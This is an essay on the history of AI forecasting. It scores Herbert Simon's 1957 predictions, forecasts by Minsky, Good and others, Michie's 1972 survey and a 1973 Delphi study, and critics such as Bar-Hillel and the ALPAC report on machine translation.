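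In 1996 the division of labour was nearly the opposite. Herbert Robbins had asked in the 1930s whether three particular equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false. William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory gave the question to a program called EQP, which found a proof after searching for about eight days. McCune chose the program's settings but not the steps of the argument. This fits "discover and prove" much better. The result's importance is more doubtful, because although good mathematicians had tried the problem and failed, it mattered mainly to specialists in logic and algebra.

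In the autumn of 2026 the objections about importance disappeared. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. About 10,000 AI agents had worked for 88 hours to prove that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

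It is unclear how much human help Simon's wording allows. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis for much of the way. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, from November 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A strict judge might therefore call the proof joint work. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method behind the Navier–Stokes result after hearing of unpublished work he had done with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied a good part of the discovery.

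These doubts matter less because the two famous cases are not the only ones. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, which is less guidance than a doctoral student usually gets. The model solved or made progress on only about 9% of them, but Simon's prediction required just one important theorem.

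On the strictest reading, the computer would have to think of the statement as well as prove it, so a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not count, because Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis. Simon probably meant something less demanding. In the same talk he described the Logic Theorist as able "to discover proofs for mathematical theorems", and people had supplied those theorems. The Navier–Stokes problem falls in between, since mathematicians had asked whether the equations could break down but did not know the answer.

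If the four-colour proof counts, the prediction took 19 years to come true, about twice as long as Simon allowed. If the computer has to find most of the argument for a theorem that mathematicians in general care about, the prediction took 69 years, about seven times as long as he allowed. The second reading seems closer to what Simon's audience would have understood, since he was telling them that computers could now do creative work and not just long calculations.

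Armstrong and colleagues explain why such dates are hard to predict by distinguishing achievements that need only "grind", the steady application of work and resources, from those that need insight. Project managers can estimate grind fairly well. As their example of insight, they chose the Riemann hypothesis and asked how anyone could predict when it would be solved. Nobody in 2014 could have answered by studying the hypothesis. It was solved during a wave of results in which AI played a large part. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis from December 2026, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months. This suggests that the date depended less on the difficulty of that one problem than on when machines became good at mathematics in general, which itself required insight as well as grind.

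### Music that critics value

The third prediction depended on critics accepting a computer's music as having "considerable aesthetic value," but Simon did not say how many critics had to accept it, or whether they should know that a computer wrote it. He already had one competent judge who found the ILLIAC's output aesthetically interesting. This was the safest of his four predictions because it differed from that judgment only in degree.

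The prediction about music may even have come true on time. In 1962 the composer Iannis Xenakis used an IBM 7090 computer to calculate *ST/10*, a piece for ten instruments that musicians still perform. But Xenakis wrote the formulas, and he edited the computer's output as he turned it into a score. Anyone who says that a computer proved the four-colour theorem should probably also say that a computer wrote *ST/10*, and vice versa.

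The composer David Cope left more of the work to the computer. From the 1980s, his program Experiments in Musical Intelligence analysed a composer's works and produced new pieces in the same style. At the University of Oregon in 1997, an audience heard three pieces: one by Bach, one by Cope's program in the style of Bach, and one by Steve Larson, a music professor there. Asked to identify them, the listeners took the program's piece for Bach's and Larson's for the program's.

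The result is striking for a blind test, but it came from one concert with three pieces, and the test measured whether people could identify the composer. A skilful imitation can pass as Bach without having much value of its own. Critics were divided, partly because the program drew on the music of the composers it imitated and Cope selected which results to release. Some heard only pastiche, but the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter was shaken by how good some of the pieces were. He had argued in 1979 that a program would need something like a full human life to write beautiful music.

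In 2019, Acquisition Talk accepted that computers could compose music but thought nobody seemed to listen to it. This is no longer true of popular music. In November 2025, a song by Breaking Rust, an AI-generated act, topped a Billboard chart for country downloads. But Simon did not predict sales. If critics must know that a machine wrote the music and still value it highly, even the 1990s may be too early a date for his prediction coming true.

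### Psychological theories as programs

People misquote the fourth prediction most often. Conversable Economist's version stops after "qualitative statements", which would make the prediction trivial, because almost every psychological theory in 1957 already consisted of qualitative statements. In the full wording, those statements must be about the characteristics of computer programs. In 1958 the mathematician Richard Bellman paraphrased it as a prediction that most of psychology would depend on computers. That has happened if running experiments and analysing data count, but Simon was talking about psychological theories.

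Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, wanted a theory to predict how a person would perform on a given task and to explain which mental processes the person used. A program can serve as such a theory if it solves the same problems as people and goes through similar steps. Researchers can test this by asking people to think aloud and comparing what they say with a record of the program's operations.

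Read literally, the prediction therefore comes true if more than half of the theories psychologists put forward take this form. Nobody seems to have counted, but Gigerenzer and Goldstein's history leaves little doubt that the share was lower than that in 1967. They went through the annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, whose co-founder George Miller was sympathetic to the new approach. The centre had a computer for running experiments, but as late as 1969 it had not simulated any mental process. In an average week of 1965–66 the computer was in use for 83 hours, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance. Simon recalled that even in his own department, most of the younger psychologists "did not become believers".

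Gigerenzer and Goldstein write that psychologists widely accepted that thinking is computation after personal computers reached their laboratories in the late 1970s. They argue that scientists tend to accept a tool as a model of the mind once they use it every day, as had happened earlier with statistics. If every theory that describes memory or attention as information processing counts as a qualitative statement about programs, the prediction came true for research on cognition roughly 15 years late. But Simon said "most theories in psychology", and much work on personality, emotion, mental illness and social behaviour has never taken that form, so on the natural reading the prediction is still false.

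In 1979 Simon wrote that perhaps the most important obstacles behind the delay were that psychologists did not know computers and that most campuses lacked suitable machines and software. This explanation is plausible and agrees with the Harvard figures. He could have checked it in 1957, since he knew how few psychologists had ever used a computer.

### Bellman's objection and Simon's defence

Bellman, who worked at RAND and had invented dynamic programming, an important method in operations research, replied to Simon and Newell within months. His *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* offers joking advice for anyone hoping to be honoured as a prophet in their own time: "Never make negative predictions." He called this the Principle of Optimism. Saying that machines will never do something is riskier than saying that they soon will, because a single success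 can refute the first claim, while anyone who makes the second can always ask for more time.

Bellman objected mainly to the language. Simon had said that there were now machines "that think, that learn, and that create", and Bellman considered it irresponsible to use such words about machines without carefully stating what they meant. In *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, Simon and Newell read him as calling their predictions incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. They conceded nothing on the disputed words, writing that they had offered no special definitions because they "meant by them exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans".

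Simon and Newell held that if a student who finds a proof in logic has been thinking, so has a program that finds the same proof in a similar way. At Dartmouth they had compared the Logic Theorist's output with records of students working on the same kind of problem.

But the reply does not address what people infer from such words. A student who can prove theorems in logic can also hold a conversation, recognise a face and learn a new game, so when we hear that someone "thinks", we expect these other abilities too. The Logic Theorist had none of them. McCarthy made a similar point in 2006 when he wrote that chess programs "do not know that they are chess programs". Armstrong and colleagues draw much the same lesson from the Dartmouth proposal. They argue that the Dartmouth researchers used familiar human concepts that hid a great deal of complexity, and so thought they understood the problem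 better than they did. On this question Bellman was largely right. Simon's forecasts relied on the idea that a machine with one intellectual ability would soon have the others, and the word "think" made that seem more obvious than it was.

At least three of the four predictions had failed by the deadline. If Simon was 80% sure of each and they were independent, the chance of three or more failures was about 3%. At 50% it would have been 31%. But the predictions were not fully independent, since all four depended on rapid progress in heuristic programming, and slow progress could make them all fail. The failures are therefore better treated as one large error about the pace of progress than as three separate pieces of evidence against Simon's judgement.

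Simon never accepted that the predictions were failures. In 1998 the computer scientist William Rapaport wrote to ask him for a reference for the chess prediction. In their exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and added that in the equivalent position he would make them again for the same reasons. He told Rapaport that one should read the whole article to understand those reasons.

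The article helps Simon's case in one respect. It was meant to persuade operations researchers that computers would soon do more than calculate, and anyone it persuaded in 1957 would have been right about where computing was heading. Acquisition Talk's count, that only the chess prediction had come true by 2019, looks too harsh after 2026. But the predictions did badly as timeline forecasts, and Simon could hardly call the date incidental, because "ten years" appears in the sentence that introduces the predictions and in each of the four.

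## Forecasts of human-level machines, 1957–1973

Simon's four predictions were about particular achievements, but he and a few others also forecast machines that would match or surpass people at intellectual work in general. Writers now quote these forecasts as the standard examples of early AI hype, often inaccurately. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), whose contents suggest it was written around 2000, moves one of Simon's deadlines by five years. It also quotes a genuine sentence of Marvin Minsky's but adds a boast that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets". Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, consulted the original publications for many of these forecasts. The table lists the best-known ones.

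| Forecaster | Year | Wording | Implied date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | 1957 | Machines will handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future" | None | Too vague to score |
| US Navy, as reported in the press | 1958 | A machine that will walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious | None | Too vague to score |
| Good | 1959 | "a really useful artificial brain" | 1972–1989 | Wrong |
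| Simon | 1960 | Machines capable "of doing any work that a man can do" | 1980 | Wrong |
| Minsky | 1961 | "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence" | Early 21st century | "May" rules out nothing |
| Good | 1962 | A machine that sets off "an explosive development in science" | 1978 | Wrong |
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine is "more probable than not" | 2000 | Did not happen |
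| Minsky | 1967 | "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" | 1992–1997 | Wrong then, arguably true by 2026 |
| Good | 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine, "c. 1994 ± 10" | 1984–2004 | Wrong |
| Minsky, according to *Life* magazine | 1970 | Average human intelligence in "from three to eight years" | 1973–1978 | Wrong, but Minsky denied saying it |

Excluding the *Life* quotation, six of these forecasts have a definite date, and none came true by its date. But only three people made them, and Good made four of the six.

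### Simon on "any work that a man can do"

Simon published this forecast in 1960, so its deadline was 1980. He reprinted the essay in a 1965 book that many writers cite instead, which is probably why American Heritage put the deadline at 1985.

Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was forecasting human-level AI, because the same passage describes jobs in which people would keep a comparative advantage over machines. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a person can have a comparative advantage over a machine that is better at everything. Suppose a machine does bookkeeping a hundred times as fast as a person and digs twice as fast. An hour of machine time then replaces a hundred hours of human bookkeeping but only two hours of human digging. As long as machines are scarce or expensive, their owners will use them for bookkeeping and hire people to dig.

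Muehlhauser's reading has some merit, though. Simon's list of jobs for people included "some kinds of nonprogrammed problem solving", meaning problems that no established procedure can solve. If he expected machines to be relatively weak at these, he may have imagined something less impressive than "any work" suggests today. But his twenty-year forecast was about what machines would be technically able to do, not what would be economical to have them do. It therefore seems fair to quote him as forecasting human-level capability by 1980, but not as forecasting that machines would have taken everyone's job by then.

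In 1980 people still had the jobs on Simon's list, as the economic half of his forecast predicted. But they kept them mainly because machines couldn't do the work, which wasn't the reason Simon gave. The technological half still seems false in 2026 on any reading that includes skilled manual work.

### Minsky in 1961 and 1967

Minsky was 33 when he wrote that machines "may" surpass people "within our lifetime", and he added that he believed Simon and his colleagues shared this view. Minsky died in 2016, but the deadline is loose even if one ignores the word "may", because "our lifetime" could mean that of his youngest readers.

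At a panel discussion that year, Minsky said it was possible, though he doubted it, that the IBM 704 could be as intelligent as a person "in fairly broad areas" if it only had a larger memory. Muehlhauser cites a comparison in which a 2015 Samsung phone is 2.9 million times faster than the 704, a computer from the mid-1950s. Like the Dartmouth organisers, Minsky thought the main thing lacking was good programs. He also offered to bet that a properly programmed 704 could read printed letters faster than a person, and eventually handwriting too. John Pierce, the executive director of research at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

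In 1967 Minsky wrote at the start of a textbook that he was "convinced" that few compartments of intellect would remain outside the machine's realm within a generation, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". This was stronger than the 1961 statement because it set a deadline and expressed confidence. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. The best chess computer overtook the human champion at the end of that period, but no machine could yet hold an ordinary conversation or follow a simple story as well as a child.

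By late 2026, when AI systems could converse, write software and prove famous theorems, a defender of Minsky's forecast could reasonably say that few compartments of intellect remained beyond machines. On that view, the forecast took about 59 years to come true, roughly twice as long as Minsky allowed. It did better than Simon's partly because it covered only intellect, and partly because "few" and "substantially" leave room for exceptions.

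### Good's changing dates

I. J. Good had worked on codebreaking with Turing during the war. In 1959 he guessed, without much argument, that a useful artificial brain was 13 to 30 years away, and in 1962 he explained his reasoning. A human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. Good concluded that most of the difficulty lay in building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Getting from there to a baby would cost many times as much, but he thought people could probably do it, and getting from an ordinary baby to a baby Newton would add only a small percentage. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and much more economical one. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978 and cost between about $50 million and $5 billion.

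The weak step in Good's argument is using evolutionary time to measure engineering difficulty. Evolution was not directed at producing intelligence, so the time it took may be a poor measure of how hard intelligence is to build deliberately. Engineers also don't have to follow evolution's order. They built machines that could play chess and prove theorems long before they had robots that could move over rough ground as well as a lizard. Good was right that the abilities we share with simple animals are harder than they look, but he wrongly assumed that the other abilities could not be built first.

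In 1970 Good predicted that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive around 1994, give or take ten years. His central estimate was 16 years later than the one he gave in 1962, though the comparison is rough because he defined the machine differently each time. It is sensible to revise a forecast when progress is slow, but his margin should have been much wider than ten years, since his estimate had recently moved by 16.

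### The perceptron in the press

The perceptron was a simple neural network, a program that learned by adjusting the strength of connections between artificial nerve cells. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, demonstrated it in July 1958 with the US Navy, which funded the work. After about fifty tries, a simulation on an IBM 704 learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and "be conscious of its existence".

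In the same report, Rosenblatt said only that such machines were possible in principle, but the newspaper's opening sentence said that the Navy expected them. Rosenblatt later complained about the exuberance of the press, but he had contributed to it by telling reporters that perceptrons might explore other planets.

The report's only dated claim was that a perceptron able to read and write would be ready in about a year. The machine the laboratory showed in 1960 could learn to recognise letters and simple shapes, but not to read. The undated claims have held up better than seemed likely in 1970. Neural networks can now talk, see and write, although they are vastly larger than the perceptron and use different training methods.

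### The *Life* magazine quotation

On 20 November 1970, *Life* published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach wrote that Minsky had told him "with quiet certitude" that within three to eight years a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person. It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have incalculable powers a few months after that. Darrach added that many other researchers thought this timetable too short, and that a common remark was "give us 15 years".

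If Minsky said this, it is the worst forecast by any leading AI researcher of the period. But the historian Daniel Crevier reports that Minsky vehemently denied saying it as soon as he saw it in print, and another historian, Pamela McCorduck, mentions a long written rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky said the quotation was "made up".

Darrach was careless. He spelled the robot's name "Shaky" throughout, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that Shakey could travel about the moon for months without instructions from Earth, although according to Crevier it could barely get down a straight corridor. These mistakes show that he didn't check his facts, but not that he invented quotations. Bert Raphael, one of the researchers Darrach visited, gave more damaging testimony. He told McCorduck that Darrach described watching the robot hurry from office to office, when the team was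 changing computers during his visit and never showed him anything. If Darrach made up that scene, he might also have made up quotations, and Raphael said that many of those in the article were imaginary or out of context.

The matter may not be settled. Everyone who contradicted Darrach belonged to the field he had embarrassed. We know of their denials through Crevier and McCorduck, and *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) describes both as insiders whose histories tended to celebrate the pioneers. Muehlhauser lists as an open question where Minsky's rebuttal is and what it contains. In 1997 Minsky recalled having shared John McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might take four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing it is from 1981.

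Minsky's own writing is also inconclusive. Three years earlier he had allowed a generation, so a forecast of three to eight years would have been a drastic change of mind. But people are often less careful with a reporter than in a textbook, and the part about a machine educating itself to genius level resembles what Good had been writing since 1959. Given Minsky's immediate denial and Raphael's account, the quotation is more likely than not false or badly distorted. Anyone who cites it as Minsky's forecast should mention that he denied it. Leaving it out does little to improve his record, because he undoubtedly wrote the 1967 forecast.

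The boast about pets may have a similar origin. It resembles another remark that Darrach attributed to Minsky, that if people were lucky, computers might keep them as pets. The boast does not appear in the 1967 passage that Muehlhauser reprints.

### More cautious forecasts

J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist, argued in 1960 that people and computers should work as partners, with people setting the goals and machines doing the routine work. He cited an Air Force study group that estimated machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, but he wrote that the fifteen years "may be 10 or 500".

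Muehlhauser presents this forecast as more conservative than the famous ones. It gives the same date as Simon's, but the Air Force group expected much less of the machines. Licklider was cautious mainly in admitting how little anyone knew about the date, and in recommending something that made sense whether the machines were ten years away or 500.

Claude Shannon came closest to being right. At the 1961 panel he suggested that recognising patterns or translating languages might require a different type of computer, in which no single component had an easily described function. He thought such a computer would be very difficult to invent. The large neural networks that eventually did these jobs fit his description fairly well, although they run on conventional digital chips.

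In 1963 Shannon wrote that first-rate translation would require some primitive notion of meaning and "may take some time". He expected remarkable advances in heuristic programming within ten or twenty years, but nothing spectacular from simulated nerve cells in that time without a breakthrough in knowledge of the brain. He thought the problem of machines smarter than people was "a long way in the future" and might never arise. These forecasts held up well for at least twenty years, except perhaps his optimism about heuristic programming. In the same article he wrote that forecasts of science are usually "far too conservative", so his caution did not come from a general pessimism about technology.

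McCarthy's position is harder to establish. A 1977 article quoted him as saying that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs and would take "five to 500 years". He wanted "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. Muehlhauser found no earlier example, but McCarthy had given Michie the same range in April 1972. He explained that some of the necessary discoveries were still to be made, and that probably nobody had even identified the fundamental problems.

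McCarthy may have thought differently in the 1960s. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. Moravec was a schoolboy in 1963, so his account must be secondhand, and McCarthy may have set the goal without expecting to reach it. But at the 1961 panel, McCarthy told Pierce that Pierce's general picture of what computers could do was "almost completely false", which suggests he did not then think AI might take 500 years.

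The 1977 forecast of five to 500 years was also very hard to get wrong, because people alive at the time could check only its claim that success would not come before 1982. It was a reasonable way to say that the date depended on unpredictable discoveries, but it gave funders almost no help with planning.

### The 1972 survey

The forecasts so far come from people who chose to make them in public. Donald Michie, who directed AI research at Edinburgh, polled a wider group of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, and reported the poll in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). They estimated how many years it would take a computing system to show intelligence "at adult human level". Muehlhauser gives the results from a table in a conference paper of the same year: 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50.

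AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* gives 67 respondents, but its *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* gives 63. *Michie Survey* also says it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself. Powell, who used archives, found that Michie wrote the questionnaire for a meeting of ten people at Lake Como in June 1972 and later distributed it to the 67 respondents.

The percentages don't quite fit a total of 67 or 63, since no whole number of people out of 67 rounds to 32% and none out of 63 rounds to 42%. Sixty answers, split 16, 19 and 25, would give all three percentages. Most likely, Michie polled 67 people and a few skipped this question, as he says some did with another one.

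The answer options matter more. Powell describes a scale from 5 to 50 years, and AI Impacts notes that there seems to have been no option between 20 and 50. Somebody who expected human-level AI in 35 years would have had to choose 20 or 50. AI Impacts gives the median answer as 50 years, partly because of this gap. If the 32% were spread evenly between 20 and 50 years, the median would be about 42 years, or 2014.

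The groups are easier to score than the median. The 27% who expected such a system by 1992 were wrong. The 32% whose period ended in 2022, just as ChatGPT appeared, were also wrong unless one sets a very low standard for adult intelligence. So the largest group, the 42% who expected it to take more than fifty years, was right. Michie does not seem to have asked how confident people were, so nobody can calculate a Brier score.

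AI Impacts describes the answers as roughly divided between 20, 50 and more than 50 years, which suggests that hardly anyone chose five or ten. That fits poorly with Darrach's report, only two years earlier, that many researchers were asking for 15 years. By this account, the respondents were also more cautious than the few people who had published forecasts by then.

Michie also asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered considered it negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial. Michie gave little weight to any of these figures, writing that forecasters lacked an objective basis and could only record "samples of subjective opinion".

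### Forecasts of particular products

Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, at Lockheed and the Stanford Research Institute, tried to be more specific. For *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (1973), they asked AI experts when prototypes and commercial versions of various products would appear. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and can then revise their own. Their 1974 article in IEEE Spectrum describes the results and gives the number of experts as 41.

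The article has enough detail to score several of the forecasts.

| Product | Prototype expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robot with hand–eye coordination | About 1980 | Met, though simple versions already existed in 1974 |
| Automatic identification by voice, fingerprints or face | Late 1970s | Roughly met for fingerprints, decades late for faces |
| Automatic medical diagnosis using data taken directly from patients | About 1980 | Partly met by programs for a few diseases, but doctors usually entered the data |
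| Game player that can learn a new game from a person and play at up to master level | 1980 | 2017 at the earliest, when AlphaZero mastered chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone |
| Robot tutor near the level of a human teacher | Early 1980s | 2020s at the earliest |
| Typewriter that takes dictation at normal speed as accurately as a human typist | Mid-1980s | About 2016, when Microsoft matched professional transcribers on a standard test |

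The typewriter took roughly three and a half times as long as the experts expected, much like Simon's chess champion. The game player took at least six times as long. The forecasts that did well were for narrow devices, some of which were already close to working. Those that failed worst were mostly for machines that had to cope with ordinary language or with situations their designers had not prepared them for.

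Firschein and colleagues knew about this obstacle. They discussed how much a listener has to know about the world to work out what "it" refers to in a few sentences about a car, a toy and a damaged driveway, and warned that people tend to overestimate what is possible in the near future. Neither point led to later forecasts, and a separate workshop of engineers judged all the illustrated products likely within 15 years. The Delphi method may not have helped, since the researchers found that true experts tended to rate their own expertise modestly while novices inflated theirs, and that some participants answered half-heartedly.

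Firschein and colleagues nevertheless described machines as "still remote" from human-level intelligence. Together with Michie's survey, this suggests that by 1973 many researchers had become cautious about human-level AI but were still much too optimistic about the next ten years. They may not have noticed that a tutor as good as a human teacher would need much of the general intelligence they considered remote.

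### Whether the hype has been exaggerated

Muehlhauser accepts that 1956 to 1973 was the peak of AI hype, but says people commonly exaggerate the hype implied by some of the best-known predictions. His two main examples are Simon's "any work" prediction and the *Life* quotation. He is right about *Life* but only partly right about Simon, because Simon's passage on comparative advantage qualifies his expectations for the job market much more than his expectations for machines. Good's 1962 forecast and Minsky's 1967 forecast sound just as bold in context as they do when quoted alone.

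Muehlhauser has a stronger case for the field as a whole. He found that the vast majority of early AI publications don't mention how soon human-level machines might arrive. Sceptical researchers may have had less reason than optimists to write about it, in which case the surviving forecasts are a biased sample. Pierce's exchange with McCarthy and Minsky also shows that the optimists could fail to persuade even an audience that took computers seriously. The 1972 survey is weaker evidence than it appears, because Michie ran it after a decade of disappointments, and the same people might have answered differently in 1962.

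Later testimony also suggests that the optimism went beyond a few individuals. Edward Feigenbaum, an early AI researcher, and McCorduck recalled in 1983 that the young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed that whoever understood great chess playing would understand the core of human intellect. Patrick Winston, who succeeded Minsky as head of MIT's AI laboratory, told *Fortune* in 1982 that when funding was scarce, researchers had been "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Winston had little reason to invent this, and it is a more serious charge than bad forecasting because it implies that researchers adjusted their claims to suit their funders.

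On balance, the view that the leaders badly overpromised still holds, but not everybody in the field agreed with them. Muehlhauser guessed that, at the time, he might well have shared the optimism if he had spent less than 15 hours on the subject and talked mostly to people like Simon and Minsky. With more than 40 hours of serious study, he thinks he would probably have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce, though he admits that hindsight makes this hard to judge. But Shannon's doubts were in print by 1963, and his reputation was probably greater than that of Simon or Minsky.

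## The early critics and how their own forecasts fared, 1954–1984

Critics of early AI also made forecasts, and some were as wrong as Simon's. Most said either that machines would not do a certain thing soon or that they would never do it. The first kind of forecast is easy to score after a few decades, but the second is harder because no amount of waiting can confirm it. As Bellman pointed out, though, a single success refutes it.

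### The promise of machine translation

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed journalists in New York a computer that translated Russian into English. According to Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, it had a vocabulary of 250 items and six rules of grammar. An operator who knew no Russian typed in sentences, mostly about organic chemistry, and the machine printed English translations such as "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes." Most press reports mentioned more than sixty sentences, but Hutchins could find only twelve in all the accounts of the time.

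Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, forecast that in "five, perhaps three, years" machine translation in important areas of several languages "may well be an accomplished fact", but he added that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English book out at the other. The *Christian Science Monitor* was less careful, telling readers that IBM and Georgetown expected machines to translate all languages equally well within a few years. The optimism didn't start with the journalists, many of whom copied Dostert's forecast word for word from IBM's press release.

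The demonstration was poor evidence for any forecast date. Dostert and his colleague Paul Garvin had chosen the sentences, so the result showed only that six rules were enough for those sentences. It did not show how many rules an ordinary page would need.

### Bar-Hillel and the box in the pen

The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel became the first person appointed to work on machine translation when MIT hired him in 1951. By the end of the decade he was the field's most damaging critic. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, argued as follows:

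1. In a very short story, a boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen."
2. "Pen" can mean a writing instrument or an enclosure for small children. Anyone who knows English picks the enclosure without thinking about it.
3. The surrounding words do not settle the choice for a machine. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum started much of the research, had argued that a word becomes unambiguous if one can see enough words on either side of it. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true only for intelligent readers.
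4. Readers choose correctly because they know roughly how big things are. A toy box fits in a playpen but not in a fountain pen.
5. A translating machine would need this knowledge too. Other sentences depend on other facts, so it would need a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary.
6. A list of facts would not be enough, because what people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer such things when they need them, and nobody had seriously proposed how a machine could do the same.

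Bar-Hillel concluded that fully automatic, high-quality translation was out of the question for the foreseeable future. He was willing to assume that sentences a machine would mistranslate were rare in some scientific papers, but as long as they turned up occasionally, a person would have to check the output.

He also explained why his colleagues thought they were nearly finished. A twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible English translations. If a program settles all but four words and leaves three choices for each, only about 80 translations remain, and most of the work seems done. Bar-Hillel called this a case of the "80% fallacy", because the remaining words are the hard ones. He expected the last 20% to take many times the effort of the first 80%, and a few per cent to be impossible.

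The argument is strong up to the fifth step. The weak part is the move from "nobody knows how to give a machine this knowledge" to "no existing or imaginable program" could choose the right meaning. That inference depends on what people could imagine in 1960.

### Scoring both sides on translation

Large language models now easily choose the right meaning of "pen". They use knowledge about the world, as Bar-Hillel said a translator must. They acquired it by learning to predict enormous amounts of text, so nobody had to write it down for them as an encyclopedia.

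Bar-Hillel came close to foreseeing part of this. He doubted that machines unable to learn "in a sophisticated sense of this word" would ever translate consistently well. But the survey containing his argument, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), also had a section criticising the "overestimation of statistics", and statistical learning is what eventually worked. Weaver's idea that the neighbouring words contain enough information now looks better than Bar-Hillel allowed, provided the machine has learned from billions of sentences.

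His forecast about the foreseeable future was correct on any reasonable reading, since no system came close to general, high-quality translation for at least fifty years. But he became more pessimistic over time. In the 1950s, Time's *Translation Trouble* reported that he had given up hope of translating literature by machine and was aiming at technical prose. Bar-Hillel (1962) then wrote that even for scientific material, the quality of fully automatic translation would "never approach that of qualified human translators".

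That forecast has failed. In 2018 Microsoft announced that its translations of Chinese news into English were as good as professional ones. Other researchers found that judges still preferred the human versions when they read whole documents, but the dispute would hardly have arisen if machines had not come close to professional quality. The systems have improved much since, although they remain weaker in languages with little written text, and people still check translations when a mistake would be serious.

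Dostert's forecast had failed by 1959. If rough translation of technical papers counts, it came true around 1970, when the US Air Force began using a system called Systran on Russian texts. That took about three times as long as his longer estimate. If the translations must be reliable, the date is closer to 2016, when Google switched to neural networks, which is about twelve times as long as he estimated.

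### The ALPAC report

In 1964 the US agencies that funded this research set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC. Its chairman was John Pierce of Bell Labs, who had asked Minsky three years earlier how long it would be before he won his bets. A committee text, Pierce (1965), defined machine translation as producing useful text without any human translation or editing. By this definition, the committee wrote, nobody had yet translated general scientific text by machine, and no such translation was "in immediate prospect". As evidence, it cited the project at Dostert's university, which still needed human editors after eight years.

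The final report, ALPAC (1966), favoured research on language itself and machine aids for human translators, much as Bar-Hillel had recommended. The forecast of "no immediate prospect" was modest and correct.

The ALPAC report described the near future, but many readers took it as a verdict on the whole idea of machine translation. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, writes that the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years and gave the public the impression that machine translation was hopeless. For years afterwards, he writes, it was almost shameful to be interested in the subject.

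### Taube

Mortimer Taube, a librarian, published an early book-length attack on AI in 1961. Muehlhauser stopped reading after four chapters because he found them so unpersuasive. Taube argued from Gödel's theorem that machines could not be intelligent, without explaining why the same argument would not apply to brains. He also argued that translation needs intuition, which computers cannot have. He seemed to deny that machines could learn, although he admitted that some programs had learned to play checkers. Taube was right that translation would not be easy, but Bar-Hillel had already given a much better reason.

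### What Dreyfus argued

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, wrote a far more serious critique for the RAND Corporation. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) compared what researchers had promised with what they had delivered. For example, Herbert Gelernter, who built the geometry prover, wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but they were not doing so in 1963.

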